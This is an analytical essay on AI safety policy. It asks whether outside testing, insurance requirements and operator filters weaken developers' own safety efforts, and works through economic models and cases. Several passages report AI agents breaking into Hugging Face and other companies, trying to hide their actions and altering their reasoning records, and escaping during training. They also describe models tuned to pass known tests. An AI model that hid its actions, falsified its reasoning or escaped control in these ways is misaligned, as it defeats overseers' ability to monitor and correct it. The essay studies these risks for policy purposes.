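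A developer can reasonably rely on a clean result from an outside test as long as it knows how good the test is. If the test catches the flaw only 20% of the time, a clean result still leaves about a 17% chance that the model has it. A developer that overestimates the test then releases a model it would have held back under its own rule. It would not have released the model without the outside test, so a weak test that everyone trusts can be worse than none.

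External tests of AI models are probably weaker than they look. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know, and hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that even a sound conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting models and the software around them.

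If developers treated outside test results as permission to release, they would tend to release models soon after a clean result and delay release when a tester was unavailable. Staff who asked for more time would also be told that outsiders had already cleared the model, though few people outside the company would learn of this.

The September dispute gives a little evidence on the second point. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, the White House was reported to have asked both companies to keep these models from the UK institute. The companies therefore seem not to have made release conditional on a favourable British result. But American officials may have tested the models first, and a developer that doesn't wait for a favourable result may still take more risks when it gets one.

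### Preparing for the known tests

Developers can also improve a model's results on outside tests without making it equally safe elsewhere. Suppose a model complies with 10% of harmful requests in general, but with only 1% of those in a known test because its developer trained it on similar examples. The test result makes the model look ten times safer than it is. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because staff who know which results the board will see will fix those problems first and may have less time for the rest.

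The clearest sign of gaming would be a model that does much better on familiar tests than on new tests of the same ability. Another would be results that cluster just on the safe side of a limit, as the Gujarat auditors' pollution readings did. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors choose their own measures instead of confirming those a company has picked, and that they protect their criteria against gaming. These recommendations reflect concern about gaming but don't establish how common it is.

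Some evidence suggests that published tests are a poor guide to real use. Alan Chan, a research fellow at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that evaluations published before release may not have represented how developers used the models. Models can also distort a test without any decision by the developer. Chan's colleague Sam Manning said that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to hide what they had done and alter the records of their reasoning. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review those records "super, super unreliable".

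The planned standards authority could make it easier for companies to prepare for its tests, because they would help write them. Keeping part of each test secret would help with this, but it would also make it harder for the public to judge the test's quality. If the authority's standards covered what developers must test themselves, they could also make it harder for developers to drop those tests.

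### Moving risk to stages that outsiders don't see

An outside test just before release cannot prevent harm that happens earlier. Developers use new models internally before anyone else has them, and a developer that expects close scrutiny at release has reason to be less careful before then.

Outside testing can add to this risk even if nobody relaxes a safeguard, because it can delay release while the developer keeps using the model in-house. Suppose in-house use carries a 2% chance of a serious incident each month, and the developer uses the model for two months before release. Release carries a further 5% risk, so the total is about 9%. If a month of outside testing cuts the release risk to 3% but adds a third month of in-house use, the total is still about 9%, because the extra month adds as much risk as the test removes.

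If developers were shifting risk in this way, the gap between in-house and public safeguards would grow after outside testing began, and a larger share of serious incidents would happen before release. There is good evidence of a gap. OpenAI said it intentionally left safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, and its monitoring failed to flag their actions. Anthropic said that when its models hacked the three companies, they were running without the monitoring and classifiers (automatic filters) it uses on public versions. In late September, OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

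Chan said models inside the companies often hadn't gone through much safety testing. He thought running them with safeguards against hacking switched off was potentially a factor in some recent incidents, though he didn't link it to a particular one.

Testers have a legitimate reason to switch off some safeguards, since they can't learn the most a determined attacker could do with a model unless they remove the training or filters that make it refuse. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, because watching a test needn't change what the model can do. After the incidents, OpenAI said it would monitor its most capable unreleased models more closely, aiming to alert its safety teams to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes.

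None of this shows that a developer relaxed its in-house safeguards because outsiders were checking the public version. Safeguards slow researchers down, so the gap between internal and public safeguards might be just as wide without outside testing. Still, the incidents happened in areas that most outside testing doesn't cover, and a developer could shift risk there without outsiders noticing. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that audits cover internal use, security and how a company makes safety decisions, as well as released products.

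Outside evaluators who work inside the company would see more of the development process. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that the FRONTIER Act would require developers to embed such evaluators in that process. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed giving outside teams "employee-like access". But a manager who works closely with a capable outside evaluator may come to count them as part of the team and hire one fewer tester.

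### How outside testing can strengthen internal work

Government testers have already found faults that developers fixed before release. Such a finding improves a developer's own safeguards if the developer also adds a similar test that every later model has to pass. Repairing only the reported fault makes use of the testers' search but leaves the developer's own testing unchanged. An outside finding that became an internal test for the next model would be good evidence that the developer's safeguards had improved.

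Outsiders can also bring methods that a company's staff wouldn't have thought of. The Center for Democracy and Technology lists wider perspectives and expertise, and fewer conflicts of interest, among the possible benefits of external testing. Irregular, after its own mistakes, is working with others in the cybersecurity industry on new standards for testing dangerous abilities. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, argues that testers need conditions close to a real attack to find out what a model can do. If he is right, tests in sealed environments have given both developers and outsiders an incomplete picture, and better methods would improve the tests that each group runs.

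Musk's suggestion that rivals test each other's models, including those from leading Chinese companies, has one advantage over the other proposals. Rivals would be eager to find defects, whereas the people in the circuit-board experiment had little to gain from finding one more. But rivals would also want to learn how the models work, so developers would probably give them less access than other testers.

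Concern for their reputation gives developers a reason to find faults before outside testers do, but only if the testers can make their findings public. In the constant-cost model, total risk settles at 1/L, where L is the developer's loss from a failure. Suppose L is 100 and a tester's public criticism would triple it. If the tester can always publish, risk falls from 1% to 0.33%. If contracts let the tester publish only a quarter of the time, the average loss is 150, and risk falls only to 0.67%. *Frontier AI Auditing* cautions that public information about assessments rarely reveals whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding, so the weaker effect is the safer assumption.

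Publication may not be enough either. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools she listed included ways to tell the right outsiders about failed checks and a duty to fix what the checks find. She warned that without them, evaluation could become a checkbox exercise. In October the new White House task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, which should mean more serious consequences for the developer from at least some in-house failures.

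### What developers say about outside testing

In public, developers treat outside testing as an addition to their own. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that the companies in the accord promised independent audits as well as technical controls, internal monitoring and board oversight. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, which assumes that the company has its own.

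These statements are weak evidence against compensation. A company has no reason to announce that it is doing less because others are doing more, and it could cut back in many ways without breaking any promise in the accord. Each signatory is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, but Stan's list of commitments includes no minimum size or budget for the team. A company that already had such a team could comply without hiring anyone.

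A more useful statement would list the tests a developer ran itself, the tests it left to outsiders, and any it had dropped since its previous model. Developers could include this list in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Leaving one kind of test to a better-equipped outsider might be sensible, and if the developer disclosed this, others could check that the outsider was running the test.

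### Competition and accidents

A developer might do less internal testing after outside testing begins for unrelated reasons. For example, a rival's launch is a reason to finish testing sooner whether or not anyone else is checking the model. Anthropic and OpenAI released their September models on the same day, which may be a coincidence or may be because each was watching the other.

Suppose competition shortens internal testing across the industry from ten weeks to six, and one developer lets in outside testers over the same period. If its own testing also falls from ten weeks to six, comparing before and after would wrongly attribute all four weeks to the outside testers, although developers without them cut just as much. If its testing fell to five weeks, at most one week of the cut could be due to the outside testers. Even comparing it with other developers would be unreliable, because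 there are only a few leading developers and the most careful may be the first to invite testers in.

The number of weeks spent on testing is also a poor measure of effort. Automated tests let a developer do more in less time, so testing may increase even when the testing period gets shorter. People can also work less carefully for the same number of hours, as in the circuit-board experiment.

Accidents can mislead in the opposite direction, by making it look as if outside testing makes developers more careful. After the summer's break-ins, OpenAI promised closer monitoring, and within months the leading companies had agreed to hire outside auditors. Internal effort and outside checking seem to have risen together, probably in part because the same events alarmed everyone.

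The accord's timetable will make the two even harder to separate, because each company has to form its internal safety team and hire its outside auditor by the same day, 31 December 2026. If half the companies had hired their auditors six months later than the rest, a researcher could have compared the two groups' internal teams during those six months.

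## Insurance requirements and the developer's own care

Insurers have a strong reason to demand care from the developers they cover because they may have to pay for damage from a fault they overlook, whereas an outside tester may lose little. But insurance also covers part of the developer's loss, which gives the developer less reason to be careful. The net effect depends on the policy's terms and on how much the developer could have paid without insurance.

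### How cover weakens care

The term moral hazard came into economics from the insurance trade. In 1963 Kenneth Arrow pointed out that the cost of medical care depends partly on what patients and doctors choose, so people with health insurance tend to use more care. In 1972 Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished precautions that make a loss less likely from those that make it smaller. They showed that insurance need not discourage the first kind, provided that taking them lowers the price of cover. In 1979 Steven Shavell showed that the best policy depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer that can't see how much care a customer takes should leave the customer with part of the loss.

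Suppose a developer faces a possible loss of $100 million. The chance of that loss is 5% a year if the developer takes no special care and 2% if it does. Care costs $2 million a year and cuts the expected annual loss by $3 million, from $5 million to $2 million, so an uninsured developer takes care.

Now the developer buys a policy that pays the whole loss, at a premium that doesn't depend on care. Care still prevents $3 million of expected losses, but the insurer gets all of the benefit, so the developer stops taking care and the chance of a loss rises from 2% to 5%.

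The insurer could have the developer bear 20% of the loss, as a deductible does. Care would then save the developer $0.6 million, which is less than the care costs. Care pays for itself only if the developer bears at least two-thirds of the loss, or about $67 million, which leaves the policy covering no more than a third.

Premiums work better when they depend on the developer's care. If care costs $2 million and the insurer charges $5 million without it and $2 million with it, a careful developer saves $3 million on the premium, or $1 million after paying for the care. That $1 million can pay for the insurer's inspections, so the arrangement is worthwhile as long as they cost less.

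Inspections also have to be reliable. A careless developer will claim the discount too, so real care saves $3 million multiplied by the chance that the insurer catches a false claim. That chance has to be at least two-thirds for care to be worthwhile. The insurer can instead investigate after a loss and refuse to pay if it finds a lapse. A careless developer then has a 5% chance of a $100 million loss that its policy may not cover, so the insurer needs to detect lapses only 40% of the time.

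Cohen and Dehejia's study found that car insurance without monitoring made drivers less careful, but monitoring by insurers does seem to change how people drive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites research on American drivers who let their insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to agree, and those who agreed then became 30% safer.

Paying a claim doesn't prevent harm, but some insurers also offer protection, as Harbor plans to. Suppose an insurer's monitoring service halves the chance of the $100 million loss. If the developer kept up its own care, the chance would fall from 2% to 1%. With full cover at a flat premium, the developer drops its care, so the chance is 5% without the service and 2.5% with it. That is higher than the 2% before the developer bought the policy, and the offset is 150%.

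### Developers that cannot pay for the harm

Insurance can also make a developer more careful than it would be uninsured. Suppose the developer has only $40 million and would go bankrupt if it owed more, which makes it what lawyers call judgment-proof. Taking precautions cuts its own expected loss from $2 million to $0.8 million. That $1.2 million saving is less than the precautions cost, so the developer skips them even though it has no insurance.

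If the law required this developer to carry $100 million of cover, and the insurer charged $3 million less for verified care, the developer would take care. It wouldn't buy the policy voluntarily, because the premium and care together would cost it $4 million a year, compared with an expected loss of $2 million without the policy.

| Developer can pay | Insurance | Care saves the developer | Takes care? | Chance of loss |
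|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | None | $3 million | Yes | 2% |
| $100 million | Full cover, flat premium | Nothing | No | 5% |
| $100 million | 80% cover, flat premium | $0.6 million | No | 5% |
| $100 million | Full cover, $3 million discount for care | $3 million | Yes | 2% |
| $40 million | None | $1.2 million | No | 5% |
| $40 million | Full cover, flat premium | Nothing | No | 5% |
| $40 million | Full cover, $3 million discount for care | $3 million | Yes | 2% |

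A deductible can't serve the same purpose here because this developer could never pay two-thirds of the loss. The threat of a refused claim is also weak, because even certain refusal would cost a careless developer an expected $2 million, no more than taking care costs.

The economist T. Randolph Beard noticed an opposing effect. When a company goes bankrupt, the money it spent on care would otherwise have gone to its victims, so care effectively costs a company that might go bankrupt slightly less than the amount it spends. In the example, this raises the saving only from $1.2 million to $1.24 million.

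How many AI developers are in this position depends on the size of the harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* put the most commercial cover a company could buy at about $20 billion. In 2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could each have paid that much themselves, though some smaller developers probably could not. Compulsory insurance for the largest companies therefore needs another justification, such as that a cautious insurer might counteract founders' overconfidence or the pressure of a race.

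Insurers, like developers, may be unable to pay for a very large loss. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, far more than insurers could pay. If an insurer can pay only $20 billion of a $1 trillion loss, its premium will reflect at most 2% of the value to society of preventing that loss. Weil would therefore require insurance only for harms that private money can pay for. He expects this requirement to reduce larger risks as well, because tighter security and containment help against both smaller and larger harms. The requirement seems likely to encourage those precautions, but not ones that help only in a catastrophe.

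### Underground fuel tanks

The clearest evidence on risk-based premiums comes from American gas stations. In the late 1980s, federal rules began to require owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for cleaning up leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that paid these costs and charged every owner the same small fee, whatever the condition of the tanks. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund, but Michigan closed its fund and owners there had to buy private insurance from July 1995.

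Private insurers charged much more for risky tanks. One charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old, and raised the premium after a leak. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states before and after Michigan's change.

| State | Cover after mid-1995 | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
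|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere because federal standards were forcing owners to upgrade or close old tanks. Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 leaks more than Illinois's, or 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that this larger drop meant more than 3,000 fewer leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs. Stations closed at almost the same rate in both states, so closures alone don't explain the difference. Michigan's owners seem to have dealt with their worst tanks sooner.

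The estimate depends on how one adjusts for Michigan's higher starting leak rate. If that rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.50, so private insurance would account for a difference of 0.94, or about 2,000 leaks over eight years. Owners with private insurance might also have hidden leaks to avoid higher premiums, but they faced inspections and fines of $11,000 a day for failing to report them.

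All the owners in the study were insured, so it compares two ways of pricing insurance and doesn't compare insurance with having none. For small stations, insurance may well be better than none. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that fines after a leak don't motivate small firms enough, because these firms can escape the fines by declaring bankruptcy.

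Tanks are also unusually easy to insure this way, because an insurer can check their age and material, which largely determine the risk. It is much harder to check how thoroughly a developer's staff looked for dangerous behaviour in a new model, and a check made last year may not apply to this year's model.

### Directors' liability cover

Directors' and officers' insurance pays when shareholders sue the people who run a company. *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (Baker and Griffith, 2007) found that these insurers neither monitored companies while a policy was in force nor managed the cost of defending lawsuits, although economic theory suggests that they should monitor how their clients are run. *Failed Governance* (2018), a comment on Baker and Griffith's later book, reports their finding that premiums did not vary with risk either.

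Baker and Griffith partly blame insurers' lack of supervision on the managers who choose the insurance. The managers want protection for themselves, and the shareholders pay for it, so neither the managers nor the insurers press for supervision. An AI developer's executives might likewise prefer the insurer that asks the fewest questions.

This research shows how insurers behaved, but it didn't measure how much more misconduct resulted. Baker and Griffith's *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk*, a related study of how these insurers assess clients, relied on interviews with underwriters, actuaries, brokers and lawyers. Insurers' habits can also change. Miazad (2024) interviewed industry experts and found that directors' insurers were beginning to monitor how companies handle climate risk, a risk that threatens the insurance industry's finances. A series of large AI losses might lead insurers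 to monitor AI risk in the same way.

Insurers can also save money by reducing their clients' liability without reducing harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites research finding that employment liability insurers mainly taught employers how to avoid lawsuits, and that cyber insurers hired lawyers who buried damaging information after a breach. A developer that learned to keep its safety concerns out of writing might pay lower premiums without making its model any safer.

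### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance covers losses from hacking and data breaches, and experts disagree about whether it improves security. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) told the US Treasury in May that it does not improve security. The Geneva Association, an insurance-industry think tank, says the evidence suggests that insurers do influence their clients' security. Neither is neutral, since FDD was arguing for a federal cyber reinsurance programme and the Geneva Association represents insurers.

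*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) uses insurers' accounts to argue that good insurers make a difference. Among the 20 largest American cyber insurers, the best quarter consistently had loss ratios (the share of premiums paid out in claims) more than 20% below the market's. The paper concludes that accurate pricing alone can't explain this gap, and that choosing clients carefully, requiring security controls and giving advice must also help.

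However, insurers' careful choice of clients could explain much of it. An insurer that accepts only well-protected companies will pay few claims without making any company safer. To show that requirements work, a study would have to follow the same companies before and after they bought cover, or compare insured companies with similar ones that an insurer turned away.

*Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services* suggests that both sides may be partly right. In its economic model, insurance usually leads a firm to do less to prevent a breach but more to limit the damage afterwards, because the policy helps pay for the response. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to test less before release and respond faster to incidents afterwards. That is a bad trade when the damage is hard to reverse, as when someone steals a model or uses it to help make a weapon.

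### What insurers cover in 2026

According to the newsletter *The coverage gap*, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard corporate liability policies. Berkley's exclusion would bar claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion.

An exclusion makes a company bear its own loss, as if it had no insurance. That encourages care in a company that can pay, but not in the judgment-proof developer in the example, and it removes an insurer that might have demanded care. It also affects operators at least as much as developers, because any business that uses AI buys these policies. An operator without cover might insist that the developer pay for failures of its model, and the developer would then have more at stake.

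Most policies don't mention AI, according to a think-tank report covered by Rosanes (2026) in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. An insurer that hasn't considered AI can't charge less to developers who are careful with it, so a policy that doesn't mention AI works much like cover at a flat premium. If the developer in the example thought there was an even chance that its insurer would pay, care would save it $1.5 million, which is still too little. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts that existing policies will cover most of the small AI losses seen so far, but not catastrophes, because policies exclude events such as failures of critical infrastructure and cap the payout on each claim.

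Allen (2026) makes four proposals for a stronger insurance market in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published in September by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The effects in the right-hand column follow from the $100 million example.

| Proposal | What it changes | Effect on a developer's care |
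|---|---|---|
| A database of AI incidents at NIST, the US standards agency | Insurers can base prices on past losses | More care, if each developer's premium follows its own record |
| A regulators' working group on AI exclusions | Companies learn which losses they must bear | More care where losses stay with a company that can pay |
| Licensed verifiers | Insurers can tell careful developers from careless ones | More care, if verifiers are strict |
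| A federal backstop, phased in by stages | Taxpayers bear losses above some level | Less care, unless the government charges for risk |

The database addresses a shortage of loss records, which AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* calls the main obstacle to insuring AI. Weil thinks insurers can manage without such records, as they did with satellites and nuclear reactors, by charging more when a risk is hard to judge. The higher prices would give developers a reason to make their models easier to evaluate.

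Some insurers already sell cover for AI. Weil mentions Munich Re, which has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London who back policies against chatbot errors. The AI Underwriting Company, a startup, has published a safety standard for AI agents, called AIUC-1, to go with its cover. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, a Transformer article by writers from the company, argues that insurers profit from setting standards and auditing against them. Tying premiums to a standard lets insurers see how careful their customers are and reward them for it. But if the customer is an operator, the developer benefits only if the operator chooses models partly for their safety.

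Weil cites Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies electrical products, as a precedent for testing controlled by insurers. Fire insurers backed it when it began in 1894 because they paid when buildings burned and so needed honest tests.

Developers have so far been clearer about testing than about who should pay for harm. Anthropic delayed training its next model in November and asked for mandatory checks on AI, but *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026) suggests that the company's position on liability may matter most to insurers. Weil says that some developers are open to well-designed government requirements. A developer could consistently support compulsory audits while wanting a cap on its liability for accidents. It would then have less reason to take care, although the audits would make its care easier to see.

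### An insurer owned by the developers

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, for the leading AI companies. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool safety research. All three writers work for the AI Underwriting Company, which stands to gain from a larger market for AI insurance.

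Sharing losses weakens each developer's reason to take care. Suppose five developers, each facing the $100 million loss in the example, split all losses equally. A developer that takes care prevents $3 million of expected losses but keeps only a fifth of the benefit. That fifth is $0.6 million, the same as with a 20% deductible, so left to themselves, none of the five would take care.

If a rule binds all five, each spends $2 million and saves $3 million, because it also gains from the others' care. Every member therefore wants the rule, but it needs enforcement because each would gain by quietly breaking it. Members have a reason to enforce it, since they pay for each other's accidents. Pooling research helps in a similar way, because a single developer may underinvest in safety methods that its rivals can copy, while a mutual benefits when every member uses them.

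The members share an interest in preventing only the losses that the mutual pays for, so they might agree on lenient rules for other harms. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that a mutual is unlikely to form unless the law requires developers to insure against catastrophes. It also argues against letting a developer meet that requirement through an insurer that it alone owns, because the developer would then be judging and paying for its own risk.

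### Government backstops

Under a government backstop, taxpayers pay losses above some level. Suppose the government promises, free of charge, to pay anything above $40 million. A developer with enough money to cover the whole $100 million loss then has only $40 million at stake. Care saves it only $1.2 million, so it stops taking care. The backstop has given a solvent company the same incentives as a judgment-proof one. A developer that expects a government rescue has the same reason to relax, even if no law promises one.

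The state fuel-tank funds worked similarly. They paid for cleanup at a price that didn't depend on risk, and the tanks they covered leaked more often than they would have under private insurance.

A backstop is still useful because victims of a very large accident might otherwise get nothing, and insurers may refuse to sell cover if one accident could bankrupt them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists backstops, a developers' mutual and catastrophe bonds among the possible ways to cover the worst AI losses. A backstop reduces care least if it starts above what the developer and its insurers could pay, because they still stand to lose as much as they would without it.

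A programme's design can preserve some of the incentive to take care below that point. Under FDD's proposed programme for cyber losses, insurers would bear an initial share of losses and part of the rest. The government would cap its total payments and recover some of the money later. But recovering money from a whole industry does little to encourage care, because careful companies pay for careless ones.

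Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operators of all licensed nuclear reactors can be required to help pay for an accident at any one of them. Weil suggests a similar arrangement for AI, which would give developers a reason to watch their rivals. If the developer at fault still paid first, the arrangement need not weaken that developer's own care as much as a free backstop would.

### Safe harbours for certified developers

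A legal safe harbour protects a developer from lawsuits if it meets an approved standard. California's SB 813, which failed this year, would have let developers gain this protection by meeting the standards of an accredited private body. Connecticut has enacted a weaker pilot, in which certification helps a developer in court but does not fully protect it.

A complete shield from liability works like full insurance that the developer gets by meeting the standard. Suppose the standard requires the $2 million of care in the example, and a further precaution costing $0.5 million would cut the chance of a loss from 2% to 1%. A developer that could be sued for the whole loss would take the precaution, because it would save $1 million in liability on average. A certified developer would save nothing, so it would do only what the standard requires.

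The shield can still raise care in developers with less money. Without it, a developer with $50 million would skip care and expect to lose $2.5 million. With certification, it can spend $2 million on care and owe nothing for a loss, so it takes care and the chance of a loss falls from 5% to 2%. A safe harbour thus raises care most among developers that would otherwise have fallen short of the standard and lowers it most among those that would have exceeded it.

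This assumes that the certifier checks properly. Weil warns that developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers, as banks once chose the agencies that rated their securities, and would tend to pick lenient ones. If a certifier passes developers that skip the required care, the shield protects them like full insurance for the price of a certificate, but no insurer pays the victims. Weil would instead have insurers do the checking and leave developers liable.

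*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) gives a theoretical reason to keep both testing and liability. In its model, a developer decides how novel an AI system to build, and more novel systems have less predictable effects on other people. With regulatory approval alone, the developer still builds systems that are too risky. Liability alone works only if the developer can pay for all the harm. Mandatory testing combined with liability comes close to the best outcome even when the developer can't pay for all the harm, as long as testing is cheap. A full safe harbour gives up liability in exchange for testing.

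In October, Eastland reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) that the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. But in November, officials from the administration's AI task force recommended easing liability to encourage disclosure, according to Eastland's *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (2026).

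The effect on care would depend on which liability the government eased. If a developer avoided only the penalties for what it disclosed, it would still pay for any harm, and insurers would gain information they badly need. If disclosure also reduced what the developer owed for the harm, the relief would work like free insurance. In the example, a developer whose disclosure halved its liability would save only $1.5 million by taking care, so it would stop taking care.

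## Filters run by operators and the developer's share of the safety work

An operator's filter works on live traffic, whereas an outside tester or an insurer's inspector examines a model only occasionally. The filter also partly overlaps with the model's safety training, because both stop harmful answers. These two features make it the easiest outside layer for a developer to treat as a replacement for its own safeguards.

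### How a filter works and who is responsible for what

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, describes a simple filter in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on a reasoning model called R1. After each round of conversation, software compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If a listed word appears, it sends the message and R1's answer to another DeepSeek model, V3, along with eleven safety standards. These cover areas such as illegal activity, self-harm, private data and risky financial advice. If V3 judges that the answer breaks a standard, the service can withdraw it. V3 reads only the flagged conversations, which keeps costs down, but a harmful request that uses none of the listed words never reaches it.

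On DeepSeek's own service, this filter is an internal safeguard. But R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights and run it. The weights don't include the filter, so a company that builds a product on its own copy of R1 has to supply its own filter, which is an outside layer.

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Benjamin Laufer, a researcher at Cornell Tech, illustrates the usual division of work with the example of software that summarises doctors' notes. The model's developer handles training, general testing, built-in safeguards and documentation. The medical software company handles clinical testing, further training for the task, human review and error monitoring. The developer can't foresee every clinical use, and the software company can't easily find faults already in the model.

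The chain may also include a third party, such as a bank that is the operator's customer. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), the customer knows best how it will use the system but may not know about weaknesses that others found earlier, so no one has all the relevant information.

Contracts decide how the developer and the operator split a loss, but they don't bind the person harmed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that an employee who approves an AI system's last step may face liability for an error when the designer of the faulty component that caused it does not. Drawing on Shavell's work on accident law, it argues that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability will tend to invest too little in preventing it.

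The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) advises policymakers to identify the party best placed to prevent a particular harm. For many harms, that would be the operator, which knows what the product is for. Laufer objects that policymakers who look for a single best-placed company overlook how a rule for one company changes what the others do.

### A safety rule for operators alone

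Laufer developed this objection with Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, which has since appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. Their model has one developer and one operator. In its simplest version, safety is a single number that starts at zero, and the game has four steps:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer, the operator or both.
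2. The developer raises safety from zero to a level it chooses.
3. The operator raises safety further, or adds nothing.
4. The companies sell the product and share the revenue.

Either company can also walk away, in which case both earn nothing. The developer's floor applies to the model it hands over. The operator's floor applies to the finished product, so the developer's work counts towards it.

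Revenue is proportional to the product's final safety, because customers pay more for a safer product. Each company's cost is proportional to the square of the safety it adds, so each further step costs more than the last. If the developer adds d and the operator adds o, their profits are

developer: share × r × (d + o) − c₀ × d²

operator: (1 − share) × r × (d + o) − c₁ × o²

where r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the two companies' costs.

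If r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the companies split revenue equally, the developer gets 0.5 for each unit of safety it adds. Its marginal cost is 2d, so it stops at d = 0.25. The operator faces the same choice and also adds 0.25, which brings total safety to 0.50. Each company receives 0.25, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

Now the regulator makes the operator alone responsible for meeting a safety floor of 0.49. The product already meets this floor, but if the developer adds nothing, the operator must add the whole 0.49 or walk away. It stays, because it receives 0.245 and spends 0.2401, which leaves a profit of 0.0049. The developer also receives 0.245 but spends nothing, so it earns more than the 0.1875 it made before. It therefore drops its safety work, and safety falls to 0.49.

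The developer could not have profited from this without the rule. The operator would have added 0.25 whatever the developer did, so a developer that added nothing would have received only half of that, or 0.125. The floor forces the operator to make up any shortfall, which makes the two companies' efforts substitutes. The operator adds 0.24 more than before and the developer adds 0.25 less, so the developer's reduction offsets about 104% of the operator's increase.

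A slightly lower floor is worse for safety. The developer prefers to do nothing when the floor is above 0.375, because half of the floor is then worth more than its old profit of 0.1875. At 0.40, the operator adds 0.15 more than before while the developer still withdraws 0.25, so the offset is 167%. Floors below 0.375 change nothing. Above 0.50, the operator can't meet the floor alone without losing money, so the developer has to contribute enough to keep it in business, and safety rises to the floor.

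| Developer's floor | Operator's floor | Developer adds | Operator adds | Safety | Developer's profit | Operator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.215 | 0.103 |
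| 0.50 | None | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the operator, safety doubles and both companies earn a third more than without a rule. Both gain because each company's safety work also earns money for the other, which neither considers when choosing alone. A single company that owned the whole product would receive 1 for each unit of safety and do 0.5 of each kind of work, which is what the two floors require.

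The companies couldn't reach this result by promising each other to do more, because once the developer had added 0.5, the operator would earn most by adding only 0.25, and the developer would expect that. A rule that binds both companies keeps either one from cutting back. A low floor for the developer isn't enough. In the row with floors of 0.10 and 0.45, the developer does only the minimum and safety still falls.

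The paper's own example with a floor of 0.49 differs slightly from this one because the companies renegotiate their revenue shares after they learn of the rule, choosing the split that gives them the highest combined profit. The floor raises the developer's share from half to 351/400, or about 88%. The developer then adds 0.245 instead of nothing, and the operator adds the other 0.245. Safety still falls to 0.49, the developer's profit rises to about 0.37, and the operator is left with no profit. Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 games under three different bargaining rules and found floors that backfired under each rule.

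Their theorem shows that in the safety-only game with costs of this shape, for any revenue split that gives both companies something, there is a floor for the operator that makes the product less safe than it would be with no rule. A second theorem extends this result to companies that invest in both performance and safety, as long as both companies would have invested in each without a rule.

### Where the result stops

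In this model, the rule can reduce safety only if the floor is below the level of safety the companies would have reached without it. A very strict rule could still drive the companies out of the market.

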